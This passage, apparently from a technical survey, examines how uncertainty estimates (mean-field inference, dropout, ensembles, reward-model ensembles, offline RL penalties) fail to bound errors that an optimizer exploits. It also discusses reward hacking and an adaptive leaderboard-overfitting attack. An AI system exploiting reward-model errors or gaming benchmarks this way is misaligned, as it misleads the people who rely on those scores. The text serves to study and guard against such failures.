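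Neural networks have a similar problem, even though they can represent almost any function. Regularization and limited data pull their predictions away from the truth, and Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out this bias. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. All the members missed the oscillations, so the epistemic estimate stayed low there and the misfit appeared in the noise estimate instead. A rule that subtracts only epistemic uncertainty would not penalise this error.

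*Can we trust our models?* (2026) agrees that the spread of a calibrated model cannot include such bias, but argues that people can still trust the model locally. The two papers define bias differently. Jiménez and colleagues compare predictions with the true probability for each input, whereas the 2026 paper averages over inputs that receive the same prediction. Like average calibration, this can hide large errors on the inputs an optimizer picks.

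### What each approximation leaves out

Mean-field variational inference treats the parameters as independent and looks for the distribution q of this kind with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior p. If the posterior is normal with covariance matrix Σ and q has variances Ψᵢ, the part of KL(q‖p) that depends on those variances is

$$\frac12\sum_i\Big[\Psi_i\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}-\log\Psi_i\Big].$$

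Setting the derivative to zero gives Ψᵢ = 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. For two parameters with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the variance each parameter would have if the other were known exactly. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that Ψᵢ never exceeds the true variance. When many parameters all have pairwise correlations of 0.9, Ψᵢ falls to about a tenth of the true variance.

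The effect on predictions depends on the input. Suppose the model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and the posterior correlation between θ₁ and θ₂ is 0.9. This correlation arises when the inputs in the records vary mostly along the direction (1, −1), so the records determine θ₁ − θ₂ well but θ₁ + θ₂ poorly.

| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), familiar | 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
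| (1, 1), unfamiliar | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.1 |

The approximation gives both inputs the same error bar, although their exact variances differ by a factor of 19. The ratios of approximate to exact variance average 1 across the two inputs. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, for linear regression, this average is always 1 over the principal directions of the posterior. They also prove that, with a prior that treats all directions alike, the approximate variance averaged over the training inputs is never too small. The error bars could therefore look too wide when checked on familiar data, even though they are far too narrow elsewhere.

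A Laplace approximation finds the most probable parameters and fits a normal distribution to the curvature of the posterior at that point. This leaves out any other peak. If a parameter is equally likely to be near −1 or near 1, and each peak has a standard deviation of 0.1, the true standard deviation is about 1, but the Laplace approximation gives 0.1.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a trained network at each prediction. If a unit contributes 1 to the output when it is on, and is off 10% of the time, it adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the variance. The number of training records affects this variance only through the trained weights, and the variance does not account for other values those weights might have taken.

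An ensemble usually consists of networks trained on the same records from different random starting points. Their disagreement shows how much the result depends on the training procedure, but not how much the result would change with a different sample of records. For example, least squares fits only one line to a given set of records, so an ensemble of lines fitted to the clinic's records would agree perfectly at dose 3, even with only ten records.

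Jiménez and colleagues measured this gap by simulating 20 datasets and training ten networks on each. An ordinary ensemble captured only the variation due to training. The estimates still fell short when each member was trained on resampled data, which should add some of the missing variation. In a more favourable result, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that the training procedure appears to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty, which would explain why ensembles often work well.

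Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question whether disagreement measures missing data at all. They study models that combine D random features, with D larger than the number of data points N. The average prediction of infinitely many such models equals that of a single infinitely wide model, so the variance among members measures how far a finite model is from an infinitely wide one. If the features are Gaussian, the variance is

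$$\sigma_{\text{GP}}^2(x)\,\frac{\|h\|^2}{D-N-1},$$

where σ_GP is the posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process and ‖h‖ is the norm of the infinitely wide model. This has the right shape, but its scale depends on the size of the members. With six data points, moving from 200 features to 2,000 cuts the disagreement by more than two thirds without any new evidence. For more realistic features, such as those of common neural networks, the ratio between the two variances can differ from one input to another.

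### Between clusters of data and under covariate shift

If a clinic has records of only low and high doses, a model's error bars should be wider for the doses in between. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that some approximations to the posterior cannot produce this widening. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

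Mean-field approximations and dropout both limit the variance between two points that lie on a line through the origin, one on each side. At any point between them that is closer to the origin than either, the mean-field variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two points. With dropout applied after the first layer, it is at most the larger of the two. If two clusters of data are placed this way and the standard deviation is 0.1 at both, it cannot exceed about 0.14 at those points in between with the mean-field method, or 0.1 with dropout, however far apart the clusters are.

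In the proof for dropout, the output weights are independent, so the output variance is a sum of terms, each proportional to the square of one unit's output. Each square is a convex function of the input, and so is their sum. The variance between two points therefore cannot exceed the larger of its values at those points. Correlations between weights could allow it to, but the approximation removes them, so a better prior or optimizer cannot fix the problem. Foong and colleagues also ran a slow sampling method that closely follows the exact posterior, and its error bars widened between the clusters.

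Adding a second hidden layer removes the mathematical limit, because the network can then approximate any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. But training does not necessarily find the right variance, and in Foong and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks often remained overconfident in the gap.

A nearly exact posterior has a different weakness. It can predict badly under covariate shift, which is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. The weights attached to those pixels multiply zero in every training image, so the data provide no information about them and their posterior equals their prior. If noise later makes the corner pixels nonzero, the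 network multiplies that noise by weights drawn at random from the prior. The same happens with any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. On heavily pixelated photographs, a nearly exact Bayesian network classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although the Bayesian network did better on clean images.

Ordinary training with regularization pushes the unused weights toward zero, so the corners have little effect on the network's predictions, and ensembles of such networks are robust for the same reason. For pessimism, however, this robustness is a drawback. Suppose the constant input is a warning light that was never on in the records. When the light comes on, the exact posterior's predictions become uncertain, while the regularized ensemble members all give the light almost no weight and their predictions still agree. Izmailov and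 colleagues made the Bayesian networks more accurate with a prior that keeps these weights small, but such a prior also removes most of the uncertainty about what the light means.

### Errors that all ensemble members share

Suppose J reward models score an answer, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. Each error then behaves like a shared part with variance ρσ² plus an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the scores shrinks only the individual part, so the variance of the mean's error is

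$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

Define disagreement as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared part cancels out of these distances, and the expected disagreement is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use these formulas to separate the errors that averaging removes from those that remain. For five models, they give:

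| Error correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.40σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 0.08σ² |
| 1 | σ² | 0 |

As the members' errors become more correlated, the ensemble's mean becomes less accurate, yet the members disagree less. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation across members is 0.28σ, while that of the mean's error is 0.96σ, more than three times as large. Adding members barely helps, since even 100 models would only reduce the latter to 0.95σ. Errors can become correlated when members share training data, a base model or, in offline reinforcement learning, the targets from which they learn values.

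Nobody can find the shared error from the scores alone. Suppose all five models score answer A at 0.9 and answer B at 0.6, and both answers are equally common. The scores may be exactly right, or A may be worth 0.6 and B 0.9, with every model overrating A by 0.3 and underrating B by 0.3. The scores are the same in both cases, even though A is better in the first and B is better in the second.

Afrin and Shihab turn this into a general proof. Write model j's score as

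$$r_j=q+b_j+e_j,$$

where q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is a constant offset for the prompt and eⱼ is an error that averages zero over answers. Choose any function h of the answer that also averages zero. Replace q with q + h and every eⱼ with eⱼ − h. The scores do not change and the errors still average zero, so any statistic computed from the scores also stays the same. But the shared error has changed by h, which could be anything.

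An outside measure of quality, such as a human grade or an automatic check of a mathematical answer, can distinguish the two cases. Independent noise in this measure inflates the estimate of shared error, because it looks like an error that every model makes. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures remove this inflation if their errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. They compared two outside judges from different model families and found a rank correlation between the judges' scores of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The correction would be hard to trust on the open-ended prompts, where the two judges may not be measuring the same quality.

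### How search magnifies the remaining error

Suppose a system generates K answers and returns the one with the highest mean score. Let zₖ be the mean's error on answer k, and suppose it is sub-Gaussian with constant √v. For any positive λ,

$$\mathbb E\max_k z_k\ \le\ \frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda z_k}\ \le\ \frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The best choice of λ makes the right side √(2v log K). The selected answer's error cannot exceed the largest error, so its score is too high by at most this amount on average, plus any constant offset for the prompt. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice as large. The same limit appeared earlier for independent normal draws, but here the answers need not be independent. For normal errors with σ = 1, the bound on the overstatement is:

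| Answers searched | One model | Five models, correlation 0.9 | Five models, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.91 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.57 | 1.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 5.04 | 2.35 |

Searching a million answers instead of a thousand raises the bound by only about 40%. Using five highly correlated models rather than one lowers it by just 4%.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a more general bound, σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, a measure of how strongly the choice depends on the estimates, including their noise. I is log K when picking the highest of K equally good options, and log(1/q) when picking at random from the top fraction q, however many options there are. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore overstates the value of its choice by at most about 3.03σ on average,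 provided the noise in each score has mean zero.

The √log K bound assumes that the error distribution stays the same throughout the search. A search that uses earlier scores to choose new answers can violate this assumption. If it finds an answer that the models overrate by 2 and then tries small variations on it, the models will probably overrate those by about 2 as well. Afrin and Shihab prove that the bound still holds for such a search if each new answer's error, conditional on the search so far, has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with the same constant. Calibration on the original mix of answers does not ensure this, and they note that training a policy against the scores can break the condition.

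Research on machine-learning competitions shows how much worse adaptive search can be. Suppose a contestant must guess 10,000 hidden labels, each a fair coin flip, and can ask for the accuracy of 1,000 random sets of guesses. The best set will score about 51.6% by luck. The contestant can instead take the roughly 500 sets that scored above 50%, which average about 50.4%, and submit their majority vote on each label. The vote combines these small advantages and scores about 57%, though its accuracy on new labels would still be 50%.

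In general, this attack, described in *The Ladder* (2015), can use k queries on n labels to produce an error proportional to √(k/n). If the contestant fixes all the guesses in advance and submits the best one, the error grows only as √((log k)/n), according to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves that no adaptive strategy can produce an error much larger than √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

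### When a biased estimate can still work

An uncertainty estimate can be badly miscalibrated and still lead to good choices if it is larger for riskier options and a designer tunes its scale. In the clinic's case, the standard deviation grows with distance from the recorded doses. Suppose the clinic allows doses up to 3, has 100 records and subtracts two standard deviations from the line. The rule then picks dose 3, which has a true benefit of −3. If the clinic subtracts 40 standard deviations instead, the line is still wrong and the lower bound at dose 3 is still too high, but the rule picks a dose of 0.80, which has a true benefit of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

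With 10,000 records, the same multiplier of 40 fails. The standard deviations are a tenth as large while the line's error is unchanged, so the rule picks dose 3 again. Collecting more data without retuning the multiplier would therefore have made the system less safe.

As with options A and B earlier, multiplying the reported widths by a constant makes every lower bound valid only if the constant is at least the largest ratio of overestimate to reported width. Ranking risks correctly does not limit this ratio, so a designer must find a usable limit some other way. Dern and colleagues' result for Gaussian features partly meets this need, because in that case a single factor converts disagreement into the Gaussian process variance at every input. Odgers and colleagues describe a similar case, where all the training inputs lie on one line through the origin and a single factor corrects the mean-field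 variance everywhere on that line.

The same factor would be wrong off the line. In the two-parameter example, the mean-field variance must be multiplied by 10 for the unfamiliar input and by about a half for the familiar one. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on real regression datasets. The factor that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 for familiar inputs and always higher for unfamiliar ones, often above 1.

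For an ensemble whose error correlation is 0.9 on every answer, multiplying the disagreement's standard deviation by 3.4 would give the right scale on average. Finding that multiplier requires an outside measure of quality. No multiplier helps on answers where all the models make the same mistake, because their disagreement is zero.

Jiménez and colleagues advise developers of safety-critical systems to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and to check for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. The clinic's held-out records would contain only doses between 0 and 1, so only an expert could warn that the benefit might fall at higher doses.

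## Measurements of uncertainty estimates away from the training data

Held-out data like the clinic's cannot show how uncertainty estimates behave on unfamiliar cases, so researchers also test the estimates on data chosen to differ from the training data, such as blurred photographs, scans from another hospital or harder mathematics problems. Because they know the right answers to these cases, they can compare stated uncertainty with actual error without training a policy.

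### Four measures

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with the fraction of its predictions that are correct:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where bin b holds n_b of the n predictions. Suppose a model is 95% confident in 600 predictions and gets 90% of them right, and is 60% confident in another 400 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Like other measures of average calibration, it also gives a perfect score to a forecaster who always states the base rate. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted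 probabilities and outcomes, which rewards informative predictions as well as calibrated ones.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, extends the ECE to confidence bounds. If ℓ_b is the average lower bound in a bin and f_b is how often the event actually happened, the bound error is

$$\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\max\big(\ell_b-f_b,\,0\big).$$

The bound error counts only lower bounds that are too high, the kind of error that matters for pessimism. But cases where the bound holds can offset failures in the same bin. Suppose a model gives a lower bound of 0.6 to two equally common kinds of case, in which the event's true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4. The event happens 65% of the time in that bin, so the bound error is zero, although half the bounds are too high by 0.2. A model can also score zero by making every bound too low to be useful.

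Rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of inputs by stated uncertainty matches their ranking by actual error. It is 1 if the rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning use it to compare penalties with the errors of learned environment models. It ignores scale, so dividing every error bar by 100 leaves it unchanged.

The fourth measure tests whether a model detects unfamiliar inputs. For example, researchers show pictures of letters to a classifier of handwritten digits and check whether its uncertainty rises. None of the digits is a correct answer for a letter, so the test can't show whether an error bar is wide enough.

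### What each scheme needs

| Scheme | What the estimate must get right | Most relevant measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative offline learning | Error bars at least as large as the overestimates for the actions the learned policy prefers | Size of lower-bound failures on those actions |
| Penalised rewards | Penalties at least as large as the overestimates for the answers optimization finds | Size of lower-bound failures on those answers |
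| Safe exploration | A valid lower bound at every input the system tries | Worst lower-bound failure near the edge of the safe set |
| KL penalties and quantilization | Almost no probability for actions the trusted policy never takes | Total probability the base policy gives those actions |

For conservative offline learning and penalised rewards, a high rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error can be enough to produce good choices if someone tunes the penalty multiplier. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful in any scheme where the agent can ask for help or fall back on a safe default.

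Calibration error is a weak test of a base policy. If the base policy gives a probability of 0.001 to an action that the trusted policy never takes, its calibration error barely increases, but an optimizer can still exploit that probability.

Picking the highest score does not require calibration. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that any increasing transformation of the true success probability gives the same ranking. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty makes calibration matter, because the ranking then depends on the size of the penalty relative to the score.

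Uncertainty estimates must also distinguish between the options in a given choice, as when a system picks the best of several answers to one prompt. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that confidence scores with good overall calibration often fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Image classifiers since 2019

Later benchmarks followed the approach of Ovadia and colleagues, who trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on increasingly altered inputs. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five intensities, to the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The table shows how the ECE varied across these 80 altered datasets.

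| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data. It worked well for mild distortions but much less well for severe ones. Every method became less reliable as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually mean good calibration on shifted data. Ensembles did best on most measures, but on the advertising data their median expected calibration error was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for a single network and 0.113 with temperature scaling.

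Detection of unfamiliar inputs was also unreliable. In a test that mixed ten familiar classes of bacteria with 60 unfamiliar ones, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or geographic region. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further.

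Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data helped single models but often made ensembles' calibration worse. A developer who compares methods only on familiar data could therefore choose the wrong one for shifted data.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some newer image models are underconfident on data like their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, mostly from underconfidence. On a newer set of test photographs, the ECE of three such models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, so at first it offsets the underconfidence.

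Underconfidence gives a pessimistic rule a safety margin, which recalibration on familiar data can remove. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.016 on the original test photographs. It increased the ECE of EVA, another of the newer models, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of distortion.

The least encouraging results come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its features. On clean images, the average ECE was below 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%.

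The ranking of encoders on clean data also barely predicted which would be best calibrated under cloud. At the middle level of cloud, the rank correlation between the clean and cloudy rankings was 0.07, although 16 encoders are too few for a precise figure. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not fix the poor calibration under cloud, but each ensemble consisted of five simple classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so this is only weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

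Lehmann and colleagues also found that encoders trained on satellite or aerial images changed their features less when images were corrupted than encoders trained on ordinary photographs, yet lost just as much information about the task. The satellite and aerial encoders also made more than twice as many confident errors on images whose features had moved a lot. This evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that real networks do give unfamiliar inputs familiar features, which would make error bars computed from those features, like Jin and colleagues', too narrow.

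### Language models and partial solutions

Confidence estimates for language models show similar problems. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests calibration methods on languages and subjects other than those used to fit them. One version, based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the uncalibrated probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. Another version, with a learned first stage, did better. When the language changed, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the uncalibrated probabilities.

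Process reward models produce scores closer to the ones that optimizers use. After each step of a solution, such a model estimates the probability that a language model will reach the right answer from there. Researchers can check the estimate by having the language model finish the solution many times and counting the correct answers.

Park and colleagues found that even leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, especially for weaker language models and unfamiliar, harder problems. Suppose a developer wants a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. If the process reward model estimates a 50% success rate per attempt, five attempts seem to be enough. If the true rate is 10%, five attempts produce a correct answer only 41% of the time, and the developer needs 29 attempts.

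Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two causes of the error. Let r be the predicted success rate, q₁ the true rate for the language model that generated the training labels and q₂ the true rate for the model now in use. Then

$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

With the original language model, prediction errors were centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem but were much larger on a set of geometry problems left out of training. Switching to a weaker language model made the predictions too high on average, even on familiar problems.

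An ensemble trained on the original labels would not show the second part, because every member learns the original language model's success rate and so shares the same error. Switching to a stronger language model would tend to push the error the other way, so the direction of the bias depends on how the policy changes.

### Ensemble disagreement and reward error

Penalising rewards for uncertainty works only if uncertainty tracks error, and some proposals simply assume that it does. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) penalises disagreement among value networks and among human ratings, and assumes that some function of the uncertainty bounds the reward's error.

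In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of reward models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. All members started from the same pretrained language model, but each had a different randomly initialized final layer and a different sample of the training data. Their combined predictions were well calibrated, even when the models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles.

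They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could measure the error from lack of data separately from the noise in human judgements. They then trained ensembles on a subset of comparisons labelled by that model. The rank correlation between disagreement among an ensemble's members and the ensemble's error was 0.25 for ensembles of three and rose to at most 0.36 for ensembles of 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variance in error. Using disagreement to choose which summaries to show human raters was no better than choosing them at random.

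A rank correlation of 0.36 between uncertainty and error is useful, but many large errors still come with low uncertainty. If the two followed a joint normal distribution with this correlation, about one in seven of the worst 1% of errors would have below-median uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Their results cover only summarization and models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters.

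### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a modern reward model:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks, all using features from one frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which are small trainable add-ons throughout the language model.
- Dropout before the last layer of a language model trained with Direct Preference Optimization. The reward comes from how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and 20 random dropout patterns give the spread.
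- A Bayesian linear layer on frozen features, with a Laplace approximation. Its uncertainty has the same mathematical form as Jin and colleagues' width.

The base models came from two families. Qwen 3 models are general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference comparisons. To limit computation, the tests of adapters and dropout used models with at most 4 billion parameters.

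For each method, the researchers tuned the settings on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons. They discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, then ranked the rest by a new score. They ran the final tests on RewardBench, a separate benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. They also repeated the training on two other preference datasets.

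The new score counts a prediction as confident if the reward intervals for the two answers do not overlap. If w is the fraction of comparisons a model gets right, and C_T and C_F are the fractions it gets confidently right and confidently wrong, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{w+0.2(1-w)}-\frac{C_F}{(1-w)+0.2w}.$$

For example, a model that is right 80% of the time, confidently right 40% of the time and confidently wrong 4% of the time scores 0.37. If confident errors double to 8%, the score falls to 0.25. At this accuracy, one confident error cancels about 2.3 confident successes. That weighting may be reasonable when choosing training data, but an optimizer might exploit a single confident error repeatedly.

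The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the base model mattered most. Both methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a Skywork model, but with ordinary Qwen 3 models they did worse than adapters and dropout. Gains diminished as the models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence.

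In the calibration plots for the Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all the methods had an expected calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Across the wider set of models, bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the largest Qwen 3 model.

These low bound errors do not contradict the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found. Their ensembles also made well-calibrated predictions overall, and *RewardUQ* does not report how well uncertainty ranks the errors. A bound error of 0.01 could also occur when lower bounds are 0.5 too high on 2% of comparisons.

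These bounds apply to the probability that people prefer one answer to another. If a reward model overrates both answers by the same amount, the error cancels in the comparison, but an optimizer that maximizes reward can still exploit it.

### A fixed test set and an optimizer's choices

The main limitation of *RewardUQ* is that it does not optimize anything against its reward models. This was deliberate, because training a policy makes it hard to tell whether the uncertainty estimate or something else caused a failure. A fixed test set can warn of poor uncertainty estimates, but good results on it may not carry over to the answers an optimizer finds.

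Suppose one answer in 2,000 has a large overestimate and a small error bar. A test set of 3,000 random answers has a 22% chance of containing none of these. A search through 10,000 answers has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a pessimistic score may well rank it first. Training a policy can make the problem worse by producing answers that almost never appeared in the original distribution.

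Test results carry over to a quantilizer because it can increase the average excess error, like any cost, by at most a factor of 1/q. For example, if the average excess error is 0.01 on answers sampled from the base policy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise it to at most 0.1. With q = 0.001, the limit is 10, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The test answers also have to come from the base policy itself, which a public benchmark does not ensure. A KL budget gives no such factor. Without one, researchers have to run the optimizer and grade the answers it finds, as they have done with ensembles of reward models.

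## Experiments with offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, researchers can run an optimizer and check its choices cheaply, because most benchmark tasks take place in simulators. The D4RL benchmark, for example, contains recordings of simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, made while random, mediocre or expert policies tried to make them run. A typical experiment has four steps:

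1. Train several neural networks on the recordings to predict the next state and reward. Together they form a dynamics model.
2. Let a policy practise inside this model, starting from recorded states.
3. During practice, subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted reward.
4. Run the finished policy in the simulator to find its true performance.

Scores usually run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert one. The best-known method of this kind is MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its penalised reward is

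$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where u is the model's uncertainty and λ is a weight. In theory, u should be at least as large as the difference between the true and learned dynamics. As Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out, nobody can calculate that difference without knowing the true dynamics. MOPO substitutes the largest amount of noise that any of its networks predicts. A related method, MOReL, uses the largest disagreement between any two networks.

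### Penalties compared with the model's true error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well uncertainty penalties track a dynamics model's errors. First they trained models on recordings of one policy and tested them on recordings of others. Then, to study the errors that an optimizer finds, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty and kept the five whose performance the model overestimated most. For each step these policies took in the model, they put the simulator into the same state, applied the same action and compared the simulator's next state with the model's prediction.

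The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, optimizer's choices | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, optimizer's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
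| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the networks' predicted noise with their disagreement, did best. When an optimizer chose the states, the three good penalties all lost about 0.2 on HalfCheetah but almost nothing on Hopper, so the size of the drop is hard to predict from a fixed test set.

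A correlation of this size still leaves many errors undetected. Lu and colleagues also used the penalties as alarms for the largest 1% of errors. Averaged over alarm thresholds, only about one in four alarms from the ensemble standard deviation was correct, compared with 1% of random alarms.

All the good penalties were better at detecting large errors than at detecting distance from the recordings. This can be an advantage, because a model may be accurate in states far from its data, and a policy should be free to visit those states. But the estimated uncertainty can also be low there because a network maps an unfamiliar state to familiar features, as described earlier.

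### The weight on the penalty

Lu and colleagues then searched for the best penalty, weight, number of networks and length of practice run for each of 12 datasets. MOPO averaged 34.2 with its usual settings, and the tuned versions averaged 65.2. On one Hopper dataset, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with the same type of penalty. The search raised the penalty's weight to 39, whereas MOPO's developers had tried only 1 and 5. It also lengthened the practice runs and added networks.

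Where the search selected the ensemble standard deviation, the best penalty weight ranged from 1.0 to 37.3. The shape of the penalty also mattered, so ranking states correctly was not enough for good performance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation and ranks states in almost the same order, but it never did well on Hopper and brought large gains on HalfCheetah.

Some of the improvement remained without separate tuning for each dataset. With one fixed practice length and a rule that adjusts the weight during training, the average score was 49.0, almost halfway from MOPO's score to the tuned score.

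### Shared and independent targets

Other methods skip the dynamics model and learn values directly. They train several value networks and pick the actions that maximize the networks' mean estimate minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Each network learns to predict targets, which are the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a fault in the most common way of computing these targets.

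In the common version, all the networks share one pessimistic target:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\big(\text{mean}-\text{standard deviation of the next value}\big).$$

The alternative gives each network i its own target, $y_i=r+\gamma Q_i$, where Qᵢ is that network's value for the next state and action. Pessimism then enters only at the end, when the policy picks an action. Sharing looks more cautious because it subtracts something at every step, but it can turn the penalty into a bonus:

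1. Fitting a network to a target at one point also changes its values elsewhere. Let the matrix C describe how strongly the targets at recorded points affect the values at the points that follow them. Some entries may be negative, so lowering one value can raise another.
2. Repeated fitting compounds these effects into B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …
3. Let δᵢ be the random deviations of network i that come from its starting weights. With independent targets, each network carries its own deviations through the fitting, and the standard deviation comes last. The penalty is √E[(Bδᵢ)²], which is never negative.
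4. With a shared target, the standard deviation comes first and the fitting then acts on it. The penalty is B√E[δᵢ²], which can be negative if B has negative entries.

For example, suppose the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.1 at point X and 0.5 at point Y, and lowering the target at Y by 1 raises the value at X by 0.8. With a shared target, pessimism lowers the target at Y by 0.5, which raises the value at X by 0.4. Subtracting X's own penalty of 0.1 leaves a bonus of 0.3. With independent targets and uncorrelated deviations, X gets a penalty of √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41.

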